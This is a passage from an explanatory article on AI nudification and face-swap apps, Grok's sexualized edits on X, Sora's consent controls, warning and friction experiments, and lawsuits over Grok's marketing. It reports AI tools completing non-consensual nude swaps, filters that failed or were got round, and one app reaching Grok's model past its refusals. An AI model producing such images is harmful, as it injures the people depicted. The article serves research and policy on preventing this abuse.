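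Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed all four swaps, 16 completed some and 30 blocked all four. In eight of the 16, the filter failed only for people with dark skin. The researchers didn't try to trick the filters, so a determined user might get more swaps past them. They also looked at 50 apps that only put faces into ready-made scenes. None of these offered nude scenes, but 22 had suggestive ones, with labels like "hot girls" and "bikini".

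None of the store descriptions for the tested apps mentioned undressing anyone. The researchers sorted them by the uses they promoted:

| Advertised use | Apps | Completed all four nude swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 23 | 57% |
| Entertainment | 38 | 71% |
| Swapping faces with friends or family | 45 | 73% |
| Swapping faces with celebrities | 63 | 79% |

Apps sold for fun were, if anything, unsafe more often than apps with no stated purpose, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Some apps advertised more than one use and appear in several rows.

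The developers' written rules were no better a guide to whether an app would complete the swaps. The terms of service banned sexually explicit content for 33% of the apps that completed every swap and 37% of the apps that refused every swap. A few apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but completed the swap anyway.

The difference between app stores was clearer. On iPhones, 80% of the apps completed every swap, compared with 59% on Android. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain this, because Google requires generative AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule of this kind. The two stores may also attract different developers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rule works.

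All of these figures concern the compliance rate. The attempt rate might be fairly low, because to misuse one of these apps in the way the researchers did, a person has to find a nude picture, choose a victim and upload both. Someone who does this can't pretend that the machine decided how far to go, as people could in the dice experiment with the dial. If people do misuse face-swap apps less than apps with an "undress" button, the extra steps could explain the difference even if the friendly image has no effect.

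### Who sees the harmless image?

Reviewers and parents are most likely to look at an app's store page, which can differ a lot from what users find inside. While testing apps, Daffalla and colleagues came across a tutorial screen that invited users to "put your face wherever your imagination dares", followed by a promise not to judge and a winking emoji, much like the wink Loewenstein saw in the cartoon devil. They noticed only a few such screens and did not count them, so their finding that store descriptions were innocent doesn't mean the apps were as innocent inside.

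Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, gives more examples. The watchdog group searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show a clothed woman nude or scantily dressed. These counts include apps that would only put her in a bikini.

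Many of the apps had bland names. A search for "nudify" in Apple's store led to Best Body AI — Fashion Editor, which edited an image of a woman to show her topless when the testers typed "remove all clothes". Pixnova advertised filters for turning people into action figures and Disney-style cartoons, but the first template on its home page showed a woman ripping off her dress. When the testers applied it to a picture of a woman in a sweater, the app produced a video of her baring her chest.

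The age ratings were just as misleading. The Tech Transparency Project counted 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. One, FaceTool, was rated for all ages but put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. Google told the group that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. Daffalla and colleagues also collected age ratings but published no results on them, so it isn't clear whether apps with low age ratings have weaker safeguards.

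Presenting an app as harmless fun can hide what it does from stores and parents, whether or not the developer intends it to. The developer of an app called AI Face Swap told the Tech Transparency Project that it was "designed strictly for fun and creative use" and that the company had not been aware of the problem. Eric Zeng, one of the Cornell and Georgetown researchers, told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not built to prevent this misuse and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

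Presenting an app as harmless fun does much less to hide it from people who want to misuse it, because the stores' search tools led testers to these apps. When the testers began typing "nudify" into Google's store, it suggested "nudie video apps". In Apple's store, the first result for "deepfake" was an advertisement for a face-swap app that put a clothed woman's face on a topless woman in a video.

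Apple removed 15 of the apps after the investigation, and Google removed seven. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online harm, could still easily find nudify apps in both stores with common search terms. By June, the same searches no longer brought them up, according to ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

In one investigation, testers used the app Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat to make a woman appear topless in an image, although the app relied on Grok, whose own app refused such requests. After hearing from the testers, the developer tightened the image filter, renamed the app Chat AI - Simple AI and raised its age rating from 16 to 18. Because these changes came together, any later fall in misuse might have had nothing to do with the new name.

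### Does it also lower harmful intent?

The apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue over their lifetimes. These figures measure reach and include people who only wanted to see themselves as a cartoon. Nobody knows what share of users ever tried to undress someone with the apps.

An app that presents itself as harmless fun probably has a lower misuse rate than a nudification app because it attracts so many people with other plans. Suppose a face-swap app has 100 million users and one in a thousand makes a fake nude of someone, while a nudification site has 200,000 users and half of them do. Each has 100,000 offenders, although the site's misuse rate is 500 times higher. The app's low rate would be a selection effect and would not mean it had fewer victims.

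The earlier experiments give only modest reason to think that a friendly image restrains users. Neither the official crest nor the honest AI advice had much effect, although the community name in Zurich did. A friendly image could also encourage misuse. Someone who would never visit a site that sells nudes might make one of a classmate in an app full of face-swap jokes, because there it feels like another prank. No study has measured either effect in these apps, so there is much stronger evidence that innocent branding conceals misuse than that it reduces it.

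### Apps that advertise undressing

Nudification apps are at the other extreme, because they are sold as tools for undressing people in photos. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 websites found through nonprofits' lists and articles recommending the "top" tools. They uploaded no photos, for ethical reasons, so their findings describe what the sites advertised in July 2024, not what the tools could do.

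Nineteen of the 20 sites specialized in undressing women, and a couple used phrases like "your girlfriend". Nine also offered to put the person in a sexual scene. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from 6 cents to a dollar. Eight sites made a nude for free but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the user paid.

Half of the sites stated that users must have the consent of the person in the photo. Seven put this where an ordinary user would see it, and three put it only in their terms of service. Gibson and colleagues found no site that checked whether the person had consented.

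Kaylee Williams, a researcher at Columbia, studied the features, marketing and policies of 29 undressing apps in 2025. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) summarizes the results. All 29 apps could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Twenty-six had a free trial or free tier. Almost half offered a way to have an image taken down. Some of them offered this specifically for images made without consent, so their operators evidently expected such images. Williams left out apps that didn't require users and subjects to be adults, so her sample omits the least careful part of the market.

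Even these apps don't describe what they sell as abuse. Much of the marketing was about sexual fantasy, but some of it promised "creative expression and storytelling" and membership in a community of creators. One platform used language that sounds like art writing, boasting that it "effectively subjects female bodies to the male gaze".

The popularity of nudification apps doesn't show that blunt labels fail to put people off, because the choice of words may matter. The "maximize cheating" label on Engelmann and colleagues' dial named a wrong, whereas "undress" names an act and leaves out what is wrong with it. A closer equivalent would be a button marked "make a nude without her consent", which companies are unlikely to offer.

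### Do these brands create demand or collect it?

ISD identified 181 websites that turn photos of real people into sexual images. Together they averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Some visitors probably used several sites and others only looked around, so this figure does not measure how many people made NCII. With this much traffic, though, it is important to know whether the sites give people the idea or attract people who already had it.

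ISD's data on how people reached the ten most popular sites gives some clues. It covers 161 million visits from December to February:

| How people arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 | 2.7% |

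More than three-quarters of the visits came from people who went straight to a site or searched for one, which suggests that the sites mostly serve existing demand. But the table counts visits rather than people, and it would look much the same if every user had first arrived through a link, a post or an advertisement and then returned three or four times on their own. Visits through links are also hard to interpret, because some of the links are in articles listing the best undressing apps, and readers may have searched for those articles.

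Advertisements are the most likely way to reach people who weren't looking for these tools. ISD found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in the UK between April and July 2025, although Meta had committed to stopping such promotion. Many sites also pay individuals to bring in customers. Gibson and colleagues found such schemes at eight of the 20 sites. The six that disclosed their terms paid between 25% and 50% of the revenue from new users. One site in ISD's sample claimed to have paid its promoters more than $2.6 million. Operators must believe that promotion is profitable, but promoters may earn commissions by drawing customers from rival sites, which doesn't create new demand.

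People's requests suggest that at least some of them have a motive before they choose a tool. ISD analyzed about 110,000 posts on more than 30 platforms and found users seeking fake nudes of girlfriends, former partners, sisters and cousins. One wanted pictures of a teacher to put her job at risk, a grudge that didn't come from an app's branding. On the anonymous message board 4chan, however, people who make the images earn admiring titles like "wizard", so the community may encourage them. People who post such requests in public are also unlikely to be typical of 40 million visitors.

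Activity on other sites rose after MrDeepfakes closed, which also fits the view that these services mostly attract people who already want them. But the same site can also create demand, reaching people with a grudge through search and bored people through Instagram. Even a small share of new recruits would be many people at this scale, since the 2.7% of visits that came from display advertisements amounts to 4.4 million visits.

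Some operators may already have the data to separate the effect of the brand from the effect of the tool. ISD found groups of sites with the same owner, including one that ran separate promotional accounts for audiences of different genders or sexual orientations. Five of the 20 sites in Gibson's study sold access to their AI models so that other businesses could resell the service under their own names. If the same model runs under a crude brand and a tasteful one, its operator could compare the logs to see whether the two sets of customers ask for different things. The comparison would need to account for a selection effect, because customers choose the brand themselves.

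### Sora, a playful app with consent controls

Sora came closer than most tools to combining a playful image with strict safeguards. OpenAI released the video app on September 30, 2025, along with the model described in its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The app had a TikTok-like feed of short videos and encouraged people to put themselves and their friends into absurd scenes. According to *Dream machine* (2026), it reached a million downloads within five days.

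The Sora app's main safeguard was its "cameo" feature. Users recorded their own face and voice, then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, their friends or everyone. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app was otherwise meant to block depictions of real people, and OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic photos of people at launch. Someone who wanted a video of a colleague needed the colleague to opt in, whereas Grok would edit a stranger's photo on X.

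OpenAI tested Sora's filters on thousands of prompts designed to get around them. The filters blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. These are good results for compliance, but we can't tell from them whether Sora's playful image led to more attempts at misuse.

Much of the reported misuse involved cases the consent rule didn't cover well. Dead people can't opt in or object, and users put dead celebrities into new videos, which Robin Williams's daughter called "gross". *Dream machine* attributes some of this to the app's design, which gave users no indication that they were doing anything illegal. That explanation is plausible, but nobody measured what those users believed.

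People who agreed to appear in videos could also be shown in ways they hadn't agreed to. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, let anyone use her cameo and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile was full of similar videos of other women. Willison (2025), who quotes her account, doubts that any filter could recognize every fetish. In November a representative of Public Citizen, an advocacy group demanding that OpenAI withdraw Sora, told Fortune (2025) that women were being harassed with fetish material that the block on nudity didn't catch.

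404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok devoted to such videos. The videos clearly broke OpenAI's rules on violence, but if the women and girls in them were invented, the videos wronged no identifiable person and are harder to classify as misuse. They also show a limit of controls inside an app, since people could post them elsewhere. A statement published by the Business & Human Rights Centre raises the same problem with likenesses, because ordinary people have no practical way to find or challenge fakes of themselves across the web.

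OpenAI changed the controls several times. On October 5, five days after the launch, it let users write instructions restricting how others could use their cameos, according to Creative Bloq. It renamed cameos "characters" after losing a legal dispute with the company Cameo. By March 2026, users could see every video that included their character, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could withdraw access at any time. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

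OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also describes a change in the other direction. Users could now make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had consented. OpenAI had replaced permission from the person shown with a promise from the user. Seven of Gibson's nudification sites displayed the same kind of promise to their customers, but OpenAI, unlike those sites, backed it with filters, which it described as even stricter than those for characters.

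There was little time to see whether this version worked. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), and the app and website shut down on April 26. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power. Downloads had already peaked in November at about 3.3 million, as iAfrica reported. The closure therefore isn't evidence that misuse had become unmanageable, or that the controls had worked.

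Sora may return in a more serious form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a possible revival. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for professional filmmakers, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. This version would probably have different customers, prices and controls, so a lower misuse rate wouldn't show that Sora's playful image had caused the earlier misuse.

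## Does making misuse slower or less public reduce it?

Much of the difference between a face-swap app and Grok's account on X is friction. Misusing the app takes several steps, whereas a single public request to Grok could produce and publish an abusive image. Experiments on other kinds of misconduct suggest that even slight friction stops roughly a sixth to a third of the people who encounter it. But these experiments measured searches, visits and posts, not requests to an image generator.

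### Four steps in one reply

Before chatbots joined social networks, making and spreading a fake nude usually took the four steps that Fontana and colleagues describe. Each step gave a person a chance to give up, and a public Grok reply removes most of those chances:

| Step | What could stop someone | With a public Grok reply |
|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | Having to find it, pay for it or learn to use it | The tool is already part of X |
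| Get a photo of the person | Having to search for it, save it and upload it | The photo is often already in the thread |
| Generate the image in private | Time to reconsider before anyone sees the result | Grok posts the result at once |
| Publish it elsewhere | A second decision, and the need for a site that will host it | Publication is automatic |

Fontana and colleagues mention the technical barrier, the separate place to publish and the gap between making an image and spreading it. The other deterrents in the table are plausible, but there are no figures for how many people each one stopped.

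The most important change may be that Grok on X removed the delay between making an image and publishing it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague privately can delete it the next morning, before anyone else has seen it. With Grok on X, making the image also publishes it. Having to go to a nudification site may also have put people off, because it meant admitting to themselves what they wanted. Grok required no such visit, since it was already on X, where people mostly used it to look things up, check facts and argue.

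Merging the steps of making and posting an image also added a deterrent, because a request to Grok appears in public under the user's account name. Someone using a private tool could make the image without being seen and post it anonymously.

### Warnings before a search or visit

The experiment closest to NCII tested whether a warning would keep men away from a site that traded in pictures of women. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a real men's fitness website in Australia with advertisements for a fake pornography site. The fake site offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The 528 people who clicked on an advertisement were randomly assigned either to go straight to the fake site's entrance page or to first see a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look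 under 18 is a crime. One version of the warning included a short animation of a man's arrest.

| | People | Continued past the warning | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | – | 60% |
| Text warning | 177 | 55% | 43% |
| Warning with animation | 249 | 47% | 38% |

The two warnings reduced the share of people who tried to enter by 28% and 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants didn't know they were being studied, so they probably behaved naturally. But clicking "enter" isn't the same as uploading a picture, and some people may have been curious about the pornography without having a picture to share. The warnings also added a page, which may have deterred some people regardless of what it said.

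People who clicked past the warning were more determined than average. About 80% of them then clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page. Developers who add a warning to a tool should therefore expect fewer attempts, but from a more committed group.

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial on the same fitness site, with 419 participants and an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of crime-prevention programs, 73% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing the material might lead to arrest in some countries. That is a reduction of about a third, similar to the later trial, though each of these two groups had only about 100 people.

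Larger studies cover actual searches for child sexual abuse material. From 2021, such searches on Pornhub in the UK brought up a warning, and from March 2022 a simple chatbot also appeared, directing people to a confidential help service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that 82% of about 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one warning. The warnings may not explain this figure, because there was no data from before they began and many of these people might have searched only once anyway. The data also counted browsing sessions, and one person could have had several.

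The chatbot offers a better test, because Pornhub switched it off for about a month in 2023:

| | Chatbot | Share of all searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet added | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | On | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Off | 0.088% |

The share fell by about a fifth while the chatbot was on and rose again after it was turned off. This suggests that the chatbot deterred some searches, but other things may have changed over the two years. For example, the wording of the warning changed twice in the two months before the chatbot was turned off.

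The content of a warning also seems to matter. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) studied Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where people browse with strong anonymity. Ahmia blocks sexual searches and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help program. The researchers varied the message for 70 days in late 2025. During that period, 15.67% of warnings led to a click on the link, up from 8.73% in the previous 70 days.

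Some of that rise may have come from the layout, because the new page put the link first. Every persuasive message still did better than a neutral one, and messages about harm to children did best. These messages don't rely on fear of getting caught, so they are useful where threats to trace people aren't credible. The result resembles that of the dial experiment, which also named the wrong involved and found that the word "cheating" deterred some people. But the Ahmia figures only measure who sought help, so they don't show whether anyone stopped looking for abuse material.

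### A pause before posting

A pause before posting might discourage people from publishing something harmful, much as a warning can discourage a search. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested this with 219,052 Twitter users who had written a reply that an algorithm flagged as offensive. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to edit, delete or send it. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

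Over six weeks, users who got the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20. The prompt had a larger effect on the replies it interrupted. People canceled 9% of them and rewrote about another 7% into something that most outside raters didn't find offensive. Nobody got more than two prompts a day, and users averaged about two over the whole experiment. More frequent prompts might have reduced offensive replies further, or people might have learned to ignore them sooner.

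The prompt also seems to have influenced what people wrote later. The group that saw it had 13% fewer users who wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a heated moment. That may describe some people who joined the bikini trend on X by copying a joke they had seen. It is less true of someone who has been thinking for weeks about humiliating a former partner.

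### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp has limited forwarding to slow the spread of messages. It first capped the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once, eventually at five. In April 2020 it lowered the cap to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded from person to person many times. WhatsApp reported that total forwarding fell 25% after the earlier limits. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) gives the company's figure for the first two weeks of the one-chat limit, a 70% drop in highly forwarded messages. Neither figure comes with a comparison group.

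Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated how messages would spread through real networks of public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Limiting forwarding to five chats instead of 256 could slow a message's spread tenfold or more, but a sufficiently catchy message still eventually reached everyone. A delay can still help, because people lose interest. Among images shared more than once, 80% stopped circulating within two days.

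Outside a simulation, people can easily get around the limits, as Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Break the Chain* when they analyzed about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups. WhatsApp's label for content forwarded many times was missing from 59% of the duplicates that should have had it. WhatsApp's 70% figure could therefore overstate the decline if people passed on the same content in ways the app didn't count.

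Slowing the spread is probably less useful against NCII than against political rumors. A false story about an election needs a large audience to do much damage, but a fake nude can harm someone as soon as it reaches a group chat at work. A forwarding limit might keep the image from spreading further without preventing the worst of the harm.

### Would a warning work inside an image generator?

Recent tests of friction in AI tools have mostly studied people who trust chatbots too much. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside AI chats that appeared when a system detected a possible false claim or other problem. Participants said they checked important claims more often, but in most logged interactions they continued without explicitly responding to the warning.

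The study has almost no data on misuse. Participants rated 198 warnings about possible false claims, but only four about unsafe or toxic content and five about evasion or circumvention. They found only one of the five evasion or circumvention warnings helpful. Five ratings are too few to support any conclusion, though a person trying to get around a rule might well be unhappy to see a warning about it.

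Chen and Gero made six chatbot designs, all of which took users more work and time. They found that users could easily evade a minimum prompt length by padding their prompts, and had to add a check for repeated text. They rejected long delays because these risked feeling punitive in an ordinary chat, though that might be an advantage when someone asks a tool to undress a person.

It is harder to find a study that added a warning, delay or identity check to an image generator and counted abusive requests. The nearest evidence comes from search and posting, where people also act quickly and often anonymously. But someone who uploads a colleague's photo and describes an edit has put in more effort than someone who types two words into a search box, and may be less willing to give up.

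An image generator would also need to detect when to show a warning. Fontana and colleagues classified only 42% of their confirmed cases as removing clothes or increasing nudity. In other cases, users asked Grok to make a dress transparent, change someone's pose or copy an outfit from a second picture. A system that checked only for explicit words would miss many of these requests, and its users might learn to ask more indirectly.

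A warning for everyone would catch these requests but would interrupt many innocent people. In the Grok data, about 97 of every 100 image conversations were not confirmed cases of abuse. A targeted warning would interrupt far fewer innocent people. The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used to find abuse flagged 1,117 conversations that a human reviewer didn't confirm, about 2.3% of all unconfirmed conversations. That is only a rough guide, since the model could see the finished images, and a warning has to appear before the tool makes one.

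Targeted friction may do little harm to ordinary use, whereas Chen and Gero's designs slowed everybody down. In the Twitter experiment, outside raters agreed that 95% of the replies chosen for a prompt were toxic, and users who got prompts didn't write significantly fewer replies overall.

### Do people get used to it or go elsewhere?

Warnings wear off with repetition. On Twitter, people became more likely to send an offensive reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt. On Pornhub, a small group kept searching despite the warning, and requests for information from the chatbot declined faster than the number of sessions in which it appeared. But the share of searches that triggered a warning also trended downward over the two years, so it isn't clear that the warnings stopped working. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the wording and design from time to time.

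Friction may initially deter frequent offenders too. Twitter users who went on to see five or more prompts canceled 11% of their first interrupted replies, the same share as users who saw only one prompt. This makes it less likely that friction affects only people who would rarely have offended anyway, at least when the offense is an insult.

Other people will go somewhere else. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned its forum for face-swapped pornography in 2018, many of the forum's more than 90,000 subscribers moved to MrDeepfakes. More recently, groups on Telegram have helped people use Grok to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The paper compares removing one app or site at a time to whack-a-mole.

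These examples show that committed communities can move, but they don't show what share of members did. Casual users have less reason to move. Someone who joined a trend on X because the tool was already there might not bother to look for another. Neither the Pornhub evaluation nor the trials on the fake sites could track people after they left, so it is unclear how many found what they wanted elsewhere.

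Friction loses its benefit only if nearly everyone it stops switches to another tool and succeeds there. Suppose a warning stops 1,000 people from making one abusive image each. If 400 of them try another tool and 200 succeed, the warning has still prevented 800 images. These numbers are invented, and the true share who switch could be much higher among people with a grudge against a particular person.

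### Paywalls deter some people and serve the rest

A fee also adds friction, and paying by card can connect a request to a real name. This should deter someone who wants to join in a joke more than someone who wants revenge. But a paywall still gives people the image once they pay, unlike a warning followed by a refusal. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz (2026), who audited 43 incidents and argued that X's paywall made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk.

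A subscription fee deters people when they sign up, but afterwards each extra image may cost them nothing, so they have no financial reason to stop at one. A charge per image keeps discouraging heavy use. The nudification sites described earlier charge per image, but their operators have little reason to set the price high enough to deter people who want to abuse a photo.

X introduced its paid limit at about the same time as other restrictions, so its separate effect isn't known. The limit didn't stop everyone, because all the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came after it. Cases continued throughout the five-week study, usually making up a few percent of each day's image conversations and peaking slightly above 6%.

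An identity check would have some of the same deterrent effect without selling access, because people would know the company could trace requests to them. In the trials on the fake sites, a mention of arrest put many people off. But an identity check would take away the privacy of people with innocent reasons to want it, such as someone making a picture about their own illness. It would also do little to discourage people who don't believe they are doing anything wrong.

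### Does privacy reduce abuse or hide it?

When a tool publishes every image automatically, its sharing rate is 100%, but victims can come across the images and outsiders can count them. Researchers and journalists measured the abuse on X by counting public images.

Exposure helps victims only if someone acts on it. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), who reported images through two channels. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. The audit shows that public abuse can stay online even after someone reports it, though it predates the surge in Grok images, and X may have handled later reports differently.

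Shame isn't dependable either. A public request can embarrass someone who posts under their own name, but many accounts are anonymous. During a trend, users can also see many others making the same request, which may reassure them. In the Twitter experiment, 2.9% of replies to posts that had triggered the algorithm were offensive when the author had seen the prompt, compared with 3.1% when the author hadn't. The difference is small, but it suggests that visible misconduct encourages more misconduct, and that people reply less offensively when others tone down their posts.

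Making images private by default would probably reduce both sharing and imitation. It could also increase the attempt rate, since people in the devil survey admitted to more when they were less worried about who would find out. Suppose a public tool makes 1,000 abusive images a day. After it becomes private by default, requests rise by half and users publish one image in five:

| | Public by default | Private by default |
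|---|---|---|
| Abusive images made | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Abusive images shared | 1,000 | 300 |

In this invented example, a researcher who counted public images would report a 70% fall in abuse, although the tool was making 50% more abusive images. The change might still be an improvement, because an image that stays on one person's phone usually does less damage than one posted under the victim's photo. But NCII includes images that nobody has shared, and the person who made one can publish it later or use it as a threat.

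A company can still check requests and images for abuse when the public can't see them. Outsiders would then depend on the company to report how much abuse it had found, and X has already refused researchers who asked for its data.

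## When does the law hold a developer responsible for how a tool is presented?

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok on November 23, 2026, and both states criticized how the companies had marketed it. In *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Rankin (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the companies removed standard safeguards and "marketed a 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity" to win users for a lagging product. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI.

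Both states sued under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead their customers, so neither has to prove that the word "spicy" made anyone misuse Grok. Virginia says the companies misrepresented their safeguards. It objects specifically to X's statements in January about blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes, because the limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website. Virginia also points to Grok's published system prompt, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a minor.

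Oregon similarly accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from sexualizing people without their consent (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026).

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, the profits from the alleged violations and a court order against further ones. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Because the claim is about misleading consumers, the court might count misled Virginians or false statements instead of images. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, a small sum for these companies, and a million would cost $2.5 billion.

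SpaceXSI replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had promptly tightened protections. It said people who try to make this material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't answer the states' claim, since a court can hold a company responsible for its own promises even if a user committed a crime.

In January 2026, the attorneys general of 35 states and territories wrote to xAI about Grok. The Pennsylvania Attorney General said the letter criticized xAI for using Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that the attorneys general accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems but thought Grok "merits special attention". One of the demands listed in the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual,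 Sexually Explicit* was that every X user should be able to stop Grok from editing their content. The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's first measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images.

California went further and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The state also opened an investigation in January but had announced no result by late November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

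Baltimore sued in March, eight months before the two states. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) makes three arguments about a tool's presentation, which are easy to confuse but require different proof. Marketing can be evidence that a company wanted people to do wrong, it can be a false promise of safety, and a playful feature can be part of a dangerous design.

### Did the company want the misuse?

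The leading US case on marketing as evidence of intent is *MGM v. Grokster*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2005. Grokster (no connection to Grok) and another company, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally. The software also had lawful uses. In 1984 the Court had refused to hold Sony responsible for illegal copying on its video recorders, largely because they had lawful uses too.

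The difference in 2005 was the companies' behavior. They had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal copying. They hadn't tried to filter out copyrighted files, and they sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". It added that the lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

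The Court used the companies' marketing as evidence of their intent. It considered StreamCast's advertising plans relevant whether or not the messages had reached anyone. A plaintiff who uses marketing this way therefore doesn't need an experiment showing that mischievous branding makes users attempt misuse more often, but does need to show that users broke the law.

Baltimore makes a similar argument about Musk's December 31 post of a picture of himself in a bikini. The city says that by posting it, Musk told users such edits were "acceptable, humorous, and encouraged", and that the post worked as marketing because he was the public face of both companies. As in *Grokster*, the city can also point to weak filters and a business that gained from heavy use.

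The analogy to *Grokster* is weaker on what the companies promoted. Napster's users were known for illegal copying, whereas "spicy" advertises sexual material, most of which is legal. Musk's picture was of himself, so consent wasn't an issue. A site that offers to undress "your girlfriend" is much closer to *Grokster*, because it advertises the wrongful act itself. *Grokster* is also a copyright ruling, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to sexual images.

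A more recent Supreme Court case, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), makes this route look harder. Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding drug cartels, partly by selling guns with Spanish names and images from Mexican history that the cartels liked. The Court unanimously rejected the claim and noted that the same guns might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A judge could reason similarly about a "Spicy" button, since many adults want erotica that harms nobody. The gun case applied a different rule, on aiding and abetting, but it suggests that a style is weak evidence of intent when it attracts ordinary customers as well as wrongdoers.

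Internal messages would be better evidence. If employees wrote that the company should keep a feature because people liked undressing strangers with it, the name of the button would hardly matter. French prosecutors have pursued a related suspicion, that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March *Le Monde* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

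### Did the company promise safety?

Baltimore's deception claim depends on the companies' most serious statements. In its rules, X allows only "consensually produced" adult nudity and promises "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. In January 2024 Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a Senate committee that X banned images that put a person's face on someone else's nude body. The city argues that these promises were false because the companies' own chatbot was producing what they prohibited.

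On this theory, a sober image can be a greater legal risk than a cheeky one that promises nothing, because a company that publishes strict rules and ignores them has made a false promise. Developers could respond by promising less, but that would not protect anyone.

The deception claim also fits awkwardly with the complaint about "spicy" marketing. If xAI openly sold Grok as the chatbot that answers what others refuse, someone who chose it for that reason would have trouble claiming to have been misled about its safeguards. Baltimore's case is strongest for people who may never have chosen Grok, such as a woman who posts a holiday photo on X and may have relied on X's rules when she posted it.

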